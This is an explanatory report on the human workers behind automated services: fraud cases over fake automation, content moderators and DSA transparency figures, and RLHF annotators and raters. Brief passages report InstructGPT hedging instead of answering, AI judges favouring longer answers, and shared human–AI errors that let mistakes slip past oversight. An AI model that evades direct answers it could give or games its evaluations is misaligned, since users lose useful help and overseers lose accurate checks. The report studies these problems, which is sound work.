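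Secrecy can also weaken oversight inside a company. Saniger allegedly told the engineers working on automation not to discuss their progress with other employees. Most of the staff therefore could not know how much the service depended on contractors, which would have made it hard to plan for a shortage.

Hidden workers may still have considerable control over individual results. A Presto worker who saw an order for 90 hamburgers could question it before entering it, whereas Waymo's remote agents see a problem only after the car sends a request for help. In that respect, Presto's customers may have been better protected than with the software alone. But a regulator can't check whether workers have enough time, training or rest if it doesn't know they exist.

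People can also underestimate how much of a service is automated. Anyone who believed the viral story about Amazon's Just Walk Out would have assumed that a person was watching every purchase.

### Starting by hand

The founders of the scheduling assistant Julie Desk did the job by hand before automating it, which is a normal way to build a service. This way, a company can collect training examples and find out whether customers want the service before it pays for the software. BGR considers teleoperation unavoidable in the early days of humanoid robots, and reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree also tells customers that most tasks will require it.

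The method sometimes works. Presto at first needed a person for every order, but its newer version needed one for about 70 percent of orders at the few restaurants that tested it. At Nate, Saniger had also bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, so the company may have hoped to replace its contractors. That would explain why it used them, but it does not excuse telling investors that software was already doing the contractors' work.

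The American cases concern what companies say about their services. The SEC objected to Presto's false and misleading statements about its technology and its human order takers, but not to its use of human order takers. The provision the SEC applied prohibits a company from obtaining money by misleading investors about something important when it offers or sells securities. Negligence is enough to violate it, so the SEC did not have to show that Presto intended to deceive anyone. Saniger's case is more serious because the government alleges that he knew his statements were false, and each of the two criminal charges carries up to 20 years in prison.

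This rule also applies outside AI. Quinn Emanuel compares Nate to Theranos, which promoted its own blood analyzer while running most samples on modified commercial machines. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 for claiming AI capabilities that the SEC said they did not have. Like Presto, they settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the rule's limits.

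Saniger's case would be the first of its kind to go to trial. His figure of 93 to 97 percent excluded failures such as declined cards and assumed that Nate's users represented the whole world. A trial could show how much such qualifications protect a defendant when people are completing nearly every order.

All these rules protect investors. The SEC's order did not require Presto to tell drive-thru customers that a worker overseas might be reading their order.

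## Content moderators and automated moderation

Social media platforms also combine software with workers whom users rarely see, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report how they use both. They must publish how often they remove or restrict posts, how much of this they automate, and how many moderators they have for each official EU language.

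### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose somebody in Germany posts a picture on Facebook with a caption that may insult an ethnic group. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, software compares the post with pictures, videos and texts that Meta has already found to break its rules. If the post is identical or nearly identical to one of them, the software usually removes it. If not, a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, can remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human moderator.

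The post then waits in a queue with posts that users have reported. Software puts the most severe, fastest-spreading and most likely violations first. A moderator decides whether the caption breaks a rule and, if so, labels the post with that rule. If the moderator removes the post, the author can ask for another review. The DSA does not allow a platform to leave this review entirely to software. An author who loses the appeal can turn to an outside dispute body, and sometimes to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions.

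Meta also uses moderators' labels to train its classifiers and to update its list of known violations, so one decision can remove thousands of later copies. Before launching a new classifier, Meta has it record what it would have done, and moderators check the results. After launch, Meta audits random samples of decisions by both software and moderators, and its engineers may investigate if appeals succeed unusually often.

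If moderators mistake a harmless dialect word for a slur, the classifier trained on their labels learns the error, and auditors who use the same rulebook may confirm it. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, warn about such shared blind spots. All three work at Meta, and they write that human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well software decides them.

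### Removals per moderator

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of user content in the EU, and software made 81 percent of these removals. Nearly half of the removed content was spam. Without spam, the automated share was 66 percent, and it varied widely between rules.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated | Appeals | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
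| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 91% | 41,000 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.3 million | 35% |

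People made most of the removals for threats and bullying, where the meaning depends on who is talking to whom. Appeals succeeded more often in categories where software made most of the removals. Software may make more mistakes in those categories, or its mistakes may be easier to recognize, since a second reviewer can see at once that a picture shows an elbow. Some of the restored posts came from appeals in an earlier period.

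Moderators made the remaining 4.5 million removals. If they also handled every Marketplace listing removal, advertisement removal and account closure that software did not, the total would be 14.6 million. Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages and about 4,600 others who judge material that needs no language, such as nudity. The larger total would mean about 1,170 removals per person in six months, or ten per working day. TikTok's ratio is similar. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, Social Media Today reported. That leaves about 14 removals per working day for each of its 3,738 moderators.

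Moderators examine far more posts than that. At 50 seconds per task, the pace some employers expect, a moderator completes about 500 in a seven-hour day. The DSA figures count only posts that a platform acted on, not those a moderator examined and left up. They also omit the time spent on audits and, in Meta's case, on much of Instagram and on posts from outside the EU. Decisions per moderator, calculated this way, are therefore almost useless for estimating the time spent on each decision.

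The same reports are more useful for estimating how many people human checking would require. At one minute per case and 35 productive hours a week, checking all 19.3 million automated removals of user content would take about 350 employees. Meta also received about 10.5 million complaints of all kinds, some of them about Instagram, which would take another 190. At five minutes per case, the two tasks together would take about 2,700 people, still far fewer than Meta listed.

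People can review what moderation software removes, but they could not review everything it leaves up. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. Even at 200 billion, checking each piece for one minute would take more than seven million employees. Reviewers can therefore only sample what stays up to find what the software missed.

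### Languages with few moderators

Meta's total doesn't show that some teams are very small. The table lists the size of some of these teams and the share of automated removals that Facebook later reversed in each language.

| Language | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram | Automated removals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| Swedish | 63 | 9.7% |
| Latvian | 3 | 10.2% |
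| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

Three people are too few to cover every shift, so Meta could not have had a Latvian, Estonian, Maltese or Irish reviewer on duty at all times. Facebook had about 370,000 monthly users in Latvia for each Latvian reviewer, compared with 58,000 in Germany and Austria for each German reviewer. The comparison is rough because many people in Latvia write in Russian. The lack of Irish reviewers is also less serious than it looks, because most people in Ireland write in English. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok also had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024.

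The reversal rates do not correspond to team size. A high rate can mean the software is poor, but also that somebody corrected its mistakes, while a low rate can mean few people appealed or nobody recognized the mistakes. The Irish rate is among the lowest in the EU, although Meta listed no reviewer who could read the posts.

### Why totals are hard to compare

Meta says that around 40,000 people work on safety and security. It has about 12,500 reviewers for EU languages and language-free material. More than 5,000 of these reviewers work in Spanish or Portuguese, for which Meta uses global teams. A headline could give any of these figures as the number of Meta's moderators. Many moderators work for contractors, and a company can move their jobs to another country, so a smaller European team does not necessarily mean that fewer people moderate European posts.

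The EU introduced standard templates to make platforms' transparency reports comparable, starting with the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from eight platforms to use them. The reports count moderators by language, so a moderator who speaks three languages can appear in three rows. Meta had listed 310 moderators for English six months earlier. It now listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4 percent worked exclusively in it. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who need no particular language and did not explain what they do.

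Counts of decisions have similar problems. Platforms must also send a record of each decision to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the platforms' own summaries. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative under its rules, but the database had 169 million. For LinkedIn the numbers were four million and 150,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked almost all of its decisions as manual, even though it had made them nearly instantly. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an earlier analysis of 439 million records, found that most decisions were automatic and that the database lacked information on language, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether small languages get worse moderation.

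### Three measures of error

Platforms report precision, recall and accuracy. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke a rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post up. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 percent, a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 52 percent.

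These figures are compatible because few posts break the rules. Suppose 100 posts in a million do. Software with Facebook's precision and recall would remove 52 of them, miss 48 and remove about two harmless posts. It would be right 99.995 percent of the time, but software that never removed anything would be right 99.99 percent of the time. YouTube reported 98.9 percent accuracy and 0.15 percent recall for user content.

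TikTok announced that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions in that period were correct, Social Media Today reported. This equals the precision in its DSA report, so it leaves out the violations that TikTok missed. Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to test such claims with a company's own records. A company that reverses a removal after looking at the same evidence again concedes a mistake. If *D* removals lead to *R* reversals, and a share *ε* of the reversals were not real concessions (for example, because the company restored a post out of goodwill), the true error rate is at least

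(1 − *ε*) × *R* ÷ *D*.

Wrongful removals that no one appeals can only raise the true error rate above this minimum. In one example, a platform promises that at most 3 percent of its removals will be errors, then makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. It has broken its promise unless more than 36 percent of the reversals were not real concessions. The paper is purely theoretical and does not apply the test to any real platform.

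TikTok's worldwide figures suggest why the test would be useful. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstatements are equal to 4.8 percent of the removals, twice the 2.4 percent error rate implied by TikTok's European precision. The figures don't disprove TikTok's claim, because they cover a different region, include removals by people and may include videos removed in an earlier quarter. TikTok could settle the question by publishing both rates for the same set of removals.

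Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that about one in ten removals worldwide was a mistake. If the same rate applied to Facebook's 23.8 million European removals, about 2.4 million of them were wrong. Appeals restored 786,000, roughly a third of that number.

### Quotas, scores and harm

The information scholar Sarah Roberts interviewed moderators for *Behind the Screen* (2019), one of the first books about the job. Some worked at a large Silicon Valley company as temporary contractors. One repeatedly objected that the company's rules did not treat blackface as hate speech by default, but had to apply them anyway. The same moderator doubted that anyone could leave the work behind after a shift.

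Casey Newton's article *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019) described a contractor's office in Phoenix that moderated Facebook. Moderators judged up to 400 posts a day, often in less than 30 seconds each, and had nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover from upsetting material. The accuracy target was for auditors to agree with 95 percent of the decisions they checked.

In a few seconds, a moderator can recognize a naked body but can't watch a video to the end or find out whether two people trading insults are friends. Quotas also encourage moderators to give the quickest defensible answer instead of asking a colleague. If the accuracy target is 95 percent and auditors check 50 decisions a week, three disagreements are enough to miss it. A moderator whom auditors would agree with 96 percent of the time would miss the target in about one week out of three by chance. A moderator can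 also get a perfect score by applying a bad rule perfectly, so it is safer to predict the auditor's answer than to report that the rule produces a bad result.

The material moderators review can cause lasting harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The Guardian reported in 2024 that more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. They were suing Meta and a contractor, so they are not a representative sample. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for a 2024 study and found that those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed, while support from colleagues seemed to help. A single survey cannot prove that the material caused the distress, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

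There is much less evidence on how the harm affects moderators' decisions. Some of Newton's interviewees said that colleagues had begun to believe the conspiracy theories in the videos they reviewed, which would affect how they judged such videos. Distress also makes people quit, and their replacements have to learn the rules and the local slang from scratch.

### Moderators sent home in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic closed moderation offices around the world. Many contractors could not work from home because the posts contained private data or were too disturbing to review with family nearby. YouTube and Facebook relied more on software at short notice, so that spring is the closest thing to an experiment on removing moderators.

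YouTube decided to remove more videos without human review and accept more mistakes.

| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |
| Videos reinstated per 1,000 removed | 7 | 14 |

About the same share of removals led to an appeal in both quarters, but twice as many appeals succeeded. YouTube then gave more work back to moderators, and removals fell to 7.9 million the following quarter.

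Facebook's enforcement figures fell for some kinds of content and rose for hate speech. The company acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury on Facebook in the second quarter, down from 1.7 million in the first. On Instagram, the number fell from 1.3 million to 275,000. Action against child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram fell from one million posts to 479,000. Facebook said it relied heavily on people to review this material and to improve the software that finds copies of it. With fewer people to identify the first copy, the software had fewer known examples to match against. Action against hate speech rose from 9.6 million posts to 22.5 million on Facebook, where the company had extended its classifiers to more languages.

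Other things changed at the same time. People in lockdown spent more time online and posted different things, and platforms wrote new rules against false medical claims. YouTube chose to let its software remove content with less certainty in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, so the extra mistakes resulted partly from that choice. It also assigned more staff to appeals, which may have raised the number that succeeded. Its quarterly removals had varied before, reaching nine million in the spring of 2019. Facebook could not always offer appeals, so its number of wrongful removals is unknown.

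The evidence is fairly strong that in 2020 software could not replace moderators without making more errors of some kind. YouTube mostly removed too much, while Facebook probably missed more of the material that its moderators normally handled. The classifiers of that time learned from labeled examples and were poor at judging context, so the result does not directly apply to the language models that platforms use in 2026.

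### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

TikTok's EU moderator count fell 41 percent, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 to 3,738 two years later, though the latest figure was 64 higher than six months earlier (Drecksler, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). The company cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025, and again in Asia and Europe in 2026 (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). Some dismissed workers are contesting the shift to AI (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

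Software has not taken over all moderation work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at both companies affect hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, and that some of the work is moving elsewhere.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use fewer outside moderation companies and rely more on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). That spring it also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce (The Straits Times, *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy*, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). The company planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation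 rollout is too fast*).

In November, Meta employees told The Guardian about "skeleton teams," some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They said the AI often removed harmless posts because it missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble getting these mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The employees see the problems firsthand, but they have reason to oppose the cuts and gave no error rates.

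### Accuracy claims for language models

Meta answered that its new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10 percent more violations. This is plausible, because a language model can read a written rule and the context of a post, and it does not get tired or upset. It may also cover Maltese better than a team with one Maltese reviewer.

Meta's statement, however, gives an average without the error rates behind it, and an average can improve while some users fare much worse. In a hypothetical example, human moderators make mistakes in 10 percent of cases in every language. Software lowers this rate to 7.5 percent for widely used languages, which account for 90 percent of cases, but raises it to 19.5 percent for less used ones. The overall error rate falls by 13 percent, to 8.7 percent, even though the rate for less used languages nearly doubles.

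Someone also has to decide what counts as a moderation mistake. After Meta changed its reviewer training in 2025, its measured prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and bullying rose, largely because reviewers labeled the samples differently. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models make the moderation decisions and label the samples, the measurements will miss any errors the models share. Meta's own count of wrongful removals more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025.

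Independent measurements are rare and cover selected cases. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish-certified dispute body, overturned 70 percent of the platform refusals to remove reported hate speech that it reviewed, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate was 83 percent for TikTok, 74 percent for Instagram, 61 percent for Facebook and 58 percent for YouTube. These are not error rates for all posts, because people who bring such disputes probably have stronger cases than average. They also do not separate decisions by software from decisions by people. Platforms do not always carry out the rulings. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reversed 295 of 491 Facebook decisions, but Meta implemented the outcome in only 32 percent of disputes.

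### Harm avoided and errors missed

Sparing people the worst material is a strong reason to automate moderation. The reason is strongest for copies of known abuse videos, since nobody needs to watch the same video twice. Charles Arthur, a journalist whom Heer quotes, points out that critics object both when platforms traumatize moderators and when they replace them.

Whether automation protects content moderators can depend on how many of them the company keeps. Suppose ten moderators each review 500 posts a day, 25 of them disturbing. Software then takes over 4,000 of the 5,000 posts, including 100 of the 250 disturbing ones. If the company keeps two moderators, each sees 75 disturbing posts a day, three times as many as before. If it keeps all ten, each sees 15 and has five times as long to review each post.

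When a platform loses its human moderators, it mainly loses the ability to notice something new. A moderator who sees the same odd phrase under 30 photographs in one shift can work out that it has become an insult and tell the people who write the rules. An older classifier has no label for it. A language model might understand the insult if asked, but someone first has to suspect that the rules are out of date. Checking random samples helps only if the reviewers know the language and are free to question the rules.

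AI-generated video now tests this ability. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta left AI-generated videos of child abuse online after users reported them. A few examples can't show that a larger human team would have removed the videos. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that the danger is greatest in countries where online abuse has already led to violence offline and where Meta's moderation was weak before the cuts.

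People who notice a problem also need someone to report it to. One Meta employee told The Guardian that they had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem, then learned that the company had disbanded those teams.

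## Annotators and raters behind language models

Companies that build language models hire annotators mainly to produce training data, whereas Meta's moderators produce it as a by-product of deciding what stays online. The annotators finish their work before the public uses the model and cannot stop it from running afterward, so they are not overseers by Sterz and colleagues' definition. But the model learns from their judgments what a good answer looks like, and people like them later decide whether it passes its tests.

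### From one choice to a model's behavior

A language model first learns only to predict the next piece of text, which doesn't make it good at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used human judgments to turn one such model, GPT-3, into the more helpful InstructGPT.

Contractors wrote demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For another 33,000 or so prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. It then trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human ratings to make high-scoring answers more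 likely.

Ranking is an efficient use of an annotator's time, because a ranking of *K* answers contains *K* × (*K* − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons. Four answers give six comparisons, and nine give 36. If *A* and *B* are the scores of two answers, the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*B* − *A*)).

Suppose somebody asks what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. One answer says the pumpkin will burst, and the other says it depends on many factors. The reward model scores them 1.00 and 0.50, which means it predicts that 62 percent of annotators will prefer the direct answer. An annotator then chooses one, and training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other. Each score moves in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. With an exaggerated step size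 of one, the scores change as follows.

| | Direct answer | Hedged answer | Predicted share preferring the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 1.00 | 0.50 | 62% |
| The annotator chooses the direct answer | 1.38 | 0.12 | 78% |
| The annotator chooses the hedged answer | 0.38 | 1.12 | 32% |

If the annotator chooses the hedged answer, the language model will get a higher reward for hedging in its next round of training. In real training, each choice changes the reward model much less, but it adjusts parameters used to score every answer, so it also slightly changes the scores of similar answers to other questions.

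When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

Training can also turn a majority view into nearly uniform behavior. If 73 percent of annotators prefer the direct answer, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is ln(73 ÷ 27), or about 1. OpenAI's method penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behavior. If the model used to give both answers equally often and the penalty has a strength of 0.2, a fully optimized model would give the direct answer 99 percent of the time, leaving the 27 percent who disagreed with almost no influence on what users see.

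Contractors also tested the finished model, InstructGPT. They preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time and recorded problems such as invented facts. OpenAI had asked them to prioritize helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests, so they judged the model by a somewhat different standard from the one it had learned. Another group of contractors, who had produced no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much. This suggests the model had not just learned the preferences of the contractors who trained it, although both groups came from the same suppliers.

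### How many annotators there are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If they shared the work equally, each ranked answers to about 825 prompts. OpenAI kept the team small so that it could communicate closely with people who did the job full-time. Developers have since published less about their methods, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built its training data.

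Google's workforce is better known because some of the workers tried to unionize. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, supplies people who rate and rewrite answers from Google's Gemini models. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic started with 25 "super raters" in May 2023. It had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 that May, after layoffs. A union organizer estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors.

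Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, so many of them probably work only a few hours a day. At an assumed $50 an hour, $4 million would pay for 80,000 hours, or 10,000 people working eight-hour days. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, so fewer than one in 100 of them can be among the 30,000 contractors.

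International estimates vary for the same reason. In 2021, Otto Kässi, Vili Lehdonvirta and Fabian Stephany estimated that online freelance platforms had 163 million registered profiles. Only about 14 million had ever obtained work, and 3.3 million had completed at least ten projects or earned $1,000. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work. Both estimates include work such as design and translation, so neither is a count of AI annotators.

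Companies would have trouble counting their annotators even if they tried. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that GlobalLogic employs some of its workers through at least seven staffing firms. More than half of the respondents had at least one other job, so adding up the suppliers' totals could count some people twice. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, usually unpaid, and a count based on paid hours would leave out that unpaid time. *Ghost Workers* concludes that developers of large AI models probably rely on tens of thousands of data workers, but that there is too little public information to establish the number.

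### From general labelers to lawyers

Annotators have often been paid little. Williams and Miceli report that American contractors earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyan workers doing similar tasks earned less than $2. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* cites International Labour Organization surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Kenyan data workers averaged $1.10 an hour. Indian workers in the surveys averaged $2.20 at outsourcing companies and $3.90 on online platforms.

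By 2026 AI companies were also paying for expertise. Recruiters offered lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared advertisements for work in law, medicine and finance in late 2026. The best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying one $24. These are advertised rates, and someone who gets ten hours of work a month at $300 an hour earns less than someone working full-time at $24.

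*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains why AI companies want experts. A model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain.

One of these professionals, whom the article calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to AI. At Mercor she joined several hundred people who wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers to them, and criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours. Nobody told her which company's AI she was training. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, then canceled it. Her next assignment was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing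 English. General labeling work had not disappeared, and professionals like her could be doing it too.

A rubric applies one person's judgment to many more outputs than a single rating does. Suppose a lawyer spends an afternoon writing ten criteria for a contract memo, and software uses them to grade 1,000 attempts by a model. If one criterion is wrong, the software repeats the mistake 1,000 times, and the lawyer may never see any of the memos. Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody runs Mercor and profits if this is true, but the pay offered to lawyers suggests that AI companies agree.

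### Working conditions and the quality of ratings

OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If all comparisons were equally difficult, each annotator would have sided with the majority view in 84 percent of cases, because two such people agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 percent, of them. Most comparisons had only one annotator, to save money, so under that assumption about one in six of their labels would go against the majority view. Taking a majority vote of three would reduce this to about one in 14, at three times the cost.

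Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since people want different things from an answer, but working conditions can also cause errors. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 69 percent of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. Nearly half of all respondents said that, at least once a week, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Only 14 percent found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. One fact-checker described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession.

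A rater at the contractor Telus said the company allowed five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. A rater who took ten minutes was paid for five, so at $14 an hour, taking twice as long to check carefully would cut effective pay to $7. Another worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed, which gives a tired tester a reason to report a trivial problem as a serious one.

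The union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and these respondents may have been unhappier than average. The survey also asked what they thought about their work but didn't measure how many mistakes they made. Still, the payment rules respondents described would reward speed over accuracy in almost any job.

### Google's Gemini raters

GlobalLogic used to tell Gemini raters to skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or math. In late 2024 it told them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" but to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). OpenAI had generally told its annotators to skip such cases.

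Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work. This is a reasonable defense if Google separates ratings of style from ratings of accuracy. If it combines them, better writing could raise Gemini's average score for medical answers even if the recommended doses were still wrong.

In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint accusing GlobalLogic of banning discussion of wages on internal forums and firing Ricardo Levario, a team leader who had circulated a survey about working conditions (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions. Fraizer later reported that GlobalLogic had forbidden content moderators to ask each other too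 many questions, while expecting them to be 97 percent accurate.

That restriction could affect the ratings as well as the workers. OpenAI had answered its contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, where it also learned which instructions were unclear. When raters can't discuss cases with each other, each has to guess what an ambiguous rule means, and a manager may not find out that it is ambiguous.

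### Raters who use AI

Low piece rates also give people a reason to let a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks. They paid 44 workers a dollar for each summary of a medical paper's abstract. To detect AI use, they trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on summaries that ChatGPT produced. They also recorded the workers' keystrokes.

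Removing duplicates left 46 summaries. Workers had produced an estimated 33 to 46 percent of them with a language model. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human, which suggests that it rarely mislabeled human writing. But the sample was very small, and summarizing is easy for language models and tedious for people.

A larger study on the platform Prolific a few weeks later found a similar rate. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model. They then divided 720 other workers into nine groups. About 28 percent of workers with no restrictions used AI. Asking workers directly not to use it and showing them the text as an image they could not copy reduced this to 16 percent. Of 31 workers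 who had almost certainly used a language model, only 11 admitted it.

The AI-assisted summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40 percent of the essential keywords, compared with 31 percent for human ones. They were also much more alike. A company that wants good summaries might not mind, but one that pays to learn what people think isn't getting what it paid for.

These figures date from 2023 and cover one kind of task, so they do not show how many professional raters use AI in 2026. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer, which may discourage AI use. But raters still have an incentive to use AI, and they can read a chatbot's opinion on a phone.

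### Replacing annotators with AI feedback

Developers can also use AI ratings openly. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers against written principles, such as a rule to choose the less harmful answer. The model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers to dangerous requests, and learns from the revisions. It then compares pairs of answers, and its choices train a reward model as an annotator's would. Anthropic combined about 183,000 AI comparisons on harmlessness with about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, so in this experiment AI replaced only part of the human feedback.

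AI feedback can work about as well as human feedback on some tasks. In a 2023 study of summarization by Google researchers, people preferred a model trained on AI feedback to an untuned baseline 71 percent of the time, and one trained on human feedback 73 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same year, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers with those of people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85 percent of cases, while people agreed with each other in 81 percent. They also found that AI judges tended to favor longer answers and could change their choice when the answers appeared in a different order.

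High agreement between an AI judge and human raters is less reassuring if the raters had help from AI. Suppose the judge agrees with unaided people 70 percent of the time, and a third of the raters secretly copy its choices. Measured agreement would rise to 80 percent (two-thirds of 70 plus one-third of 100), although the judge would be no better at predicting what people want.

AI feedback moves much of the human labor to other tasks but doesn't eliminate it. People still write the principles and rubrics, supply examples in specialized fields, look for new kinds of failure and check samples of the AI's ratings. There may be far fewer of them per rating, and each has more influence on the model.

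### Errors that people and AI share

Comparing human and AI ratings reveals errors only where the ratings differ. Suppose people and an AI judge each choose between two answers 1,000 times and each make 100 mistakes. The comparison can reveal all 200 errors if they have no mistakes in common, but none if they make the same 100 mistakes.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
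| Wrong in both sets of ratings | 10 | 70 |
| Cases where the ratings differ | 180 | 60 |
| Agreement | 82% | 94% |

When a human rater and an AI judge make mostly the same mistakes, their ratings agree more often, but seven times as many errors go unnoticed. Shared mistakes are likely if the AI judge learned from similar annotators or follows the same instructions. For example, if a rubric rewards hedging, both will approve of an evasive answer about the pumpkin.

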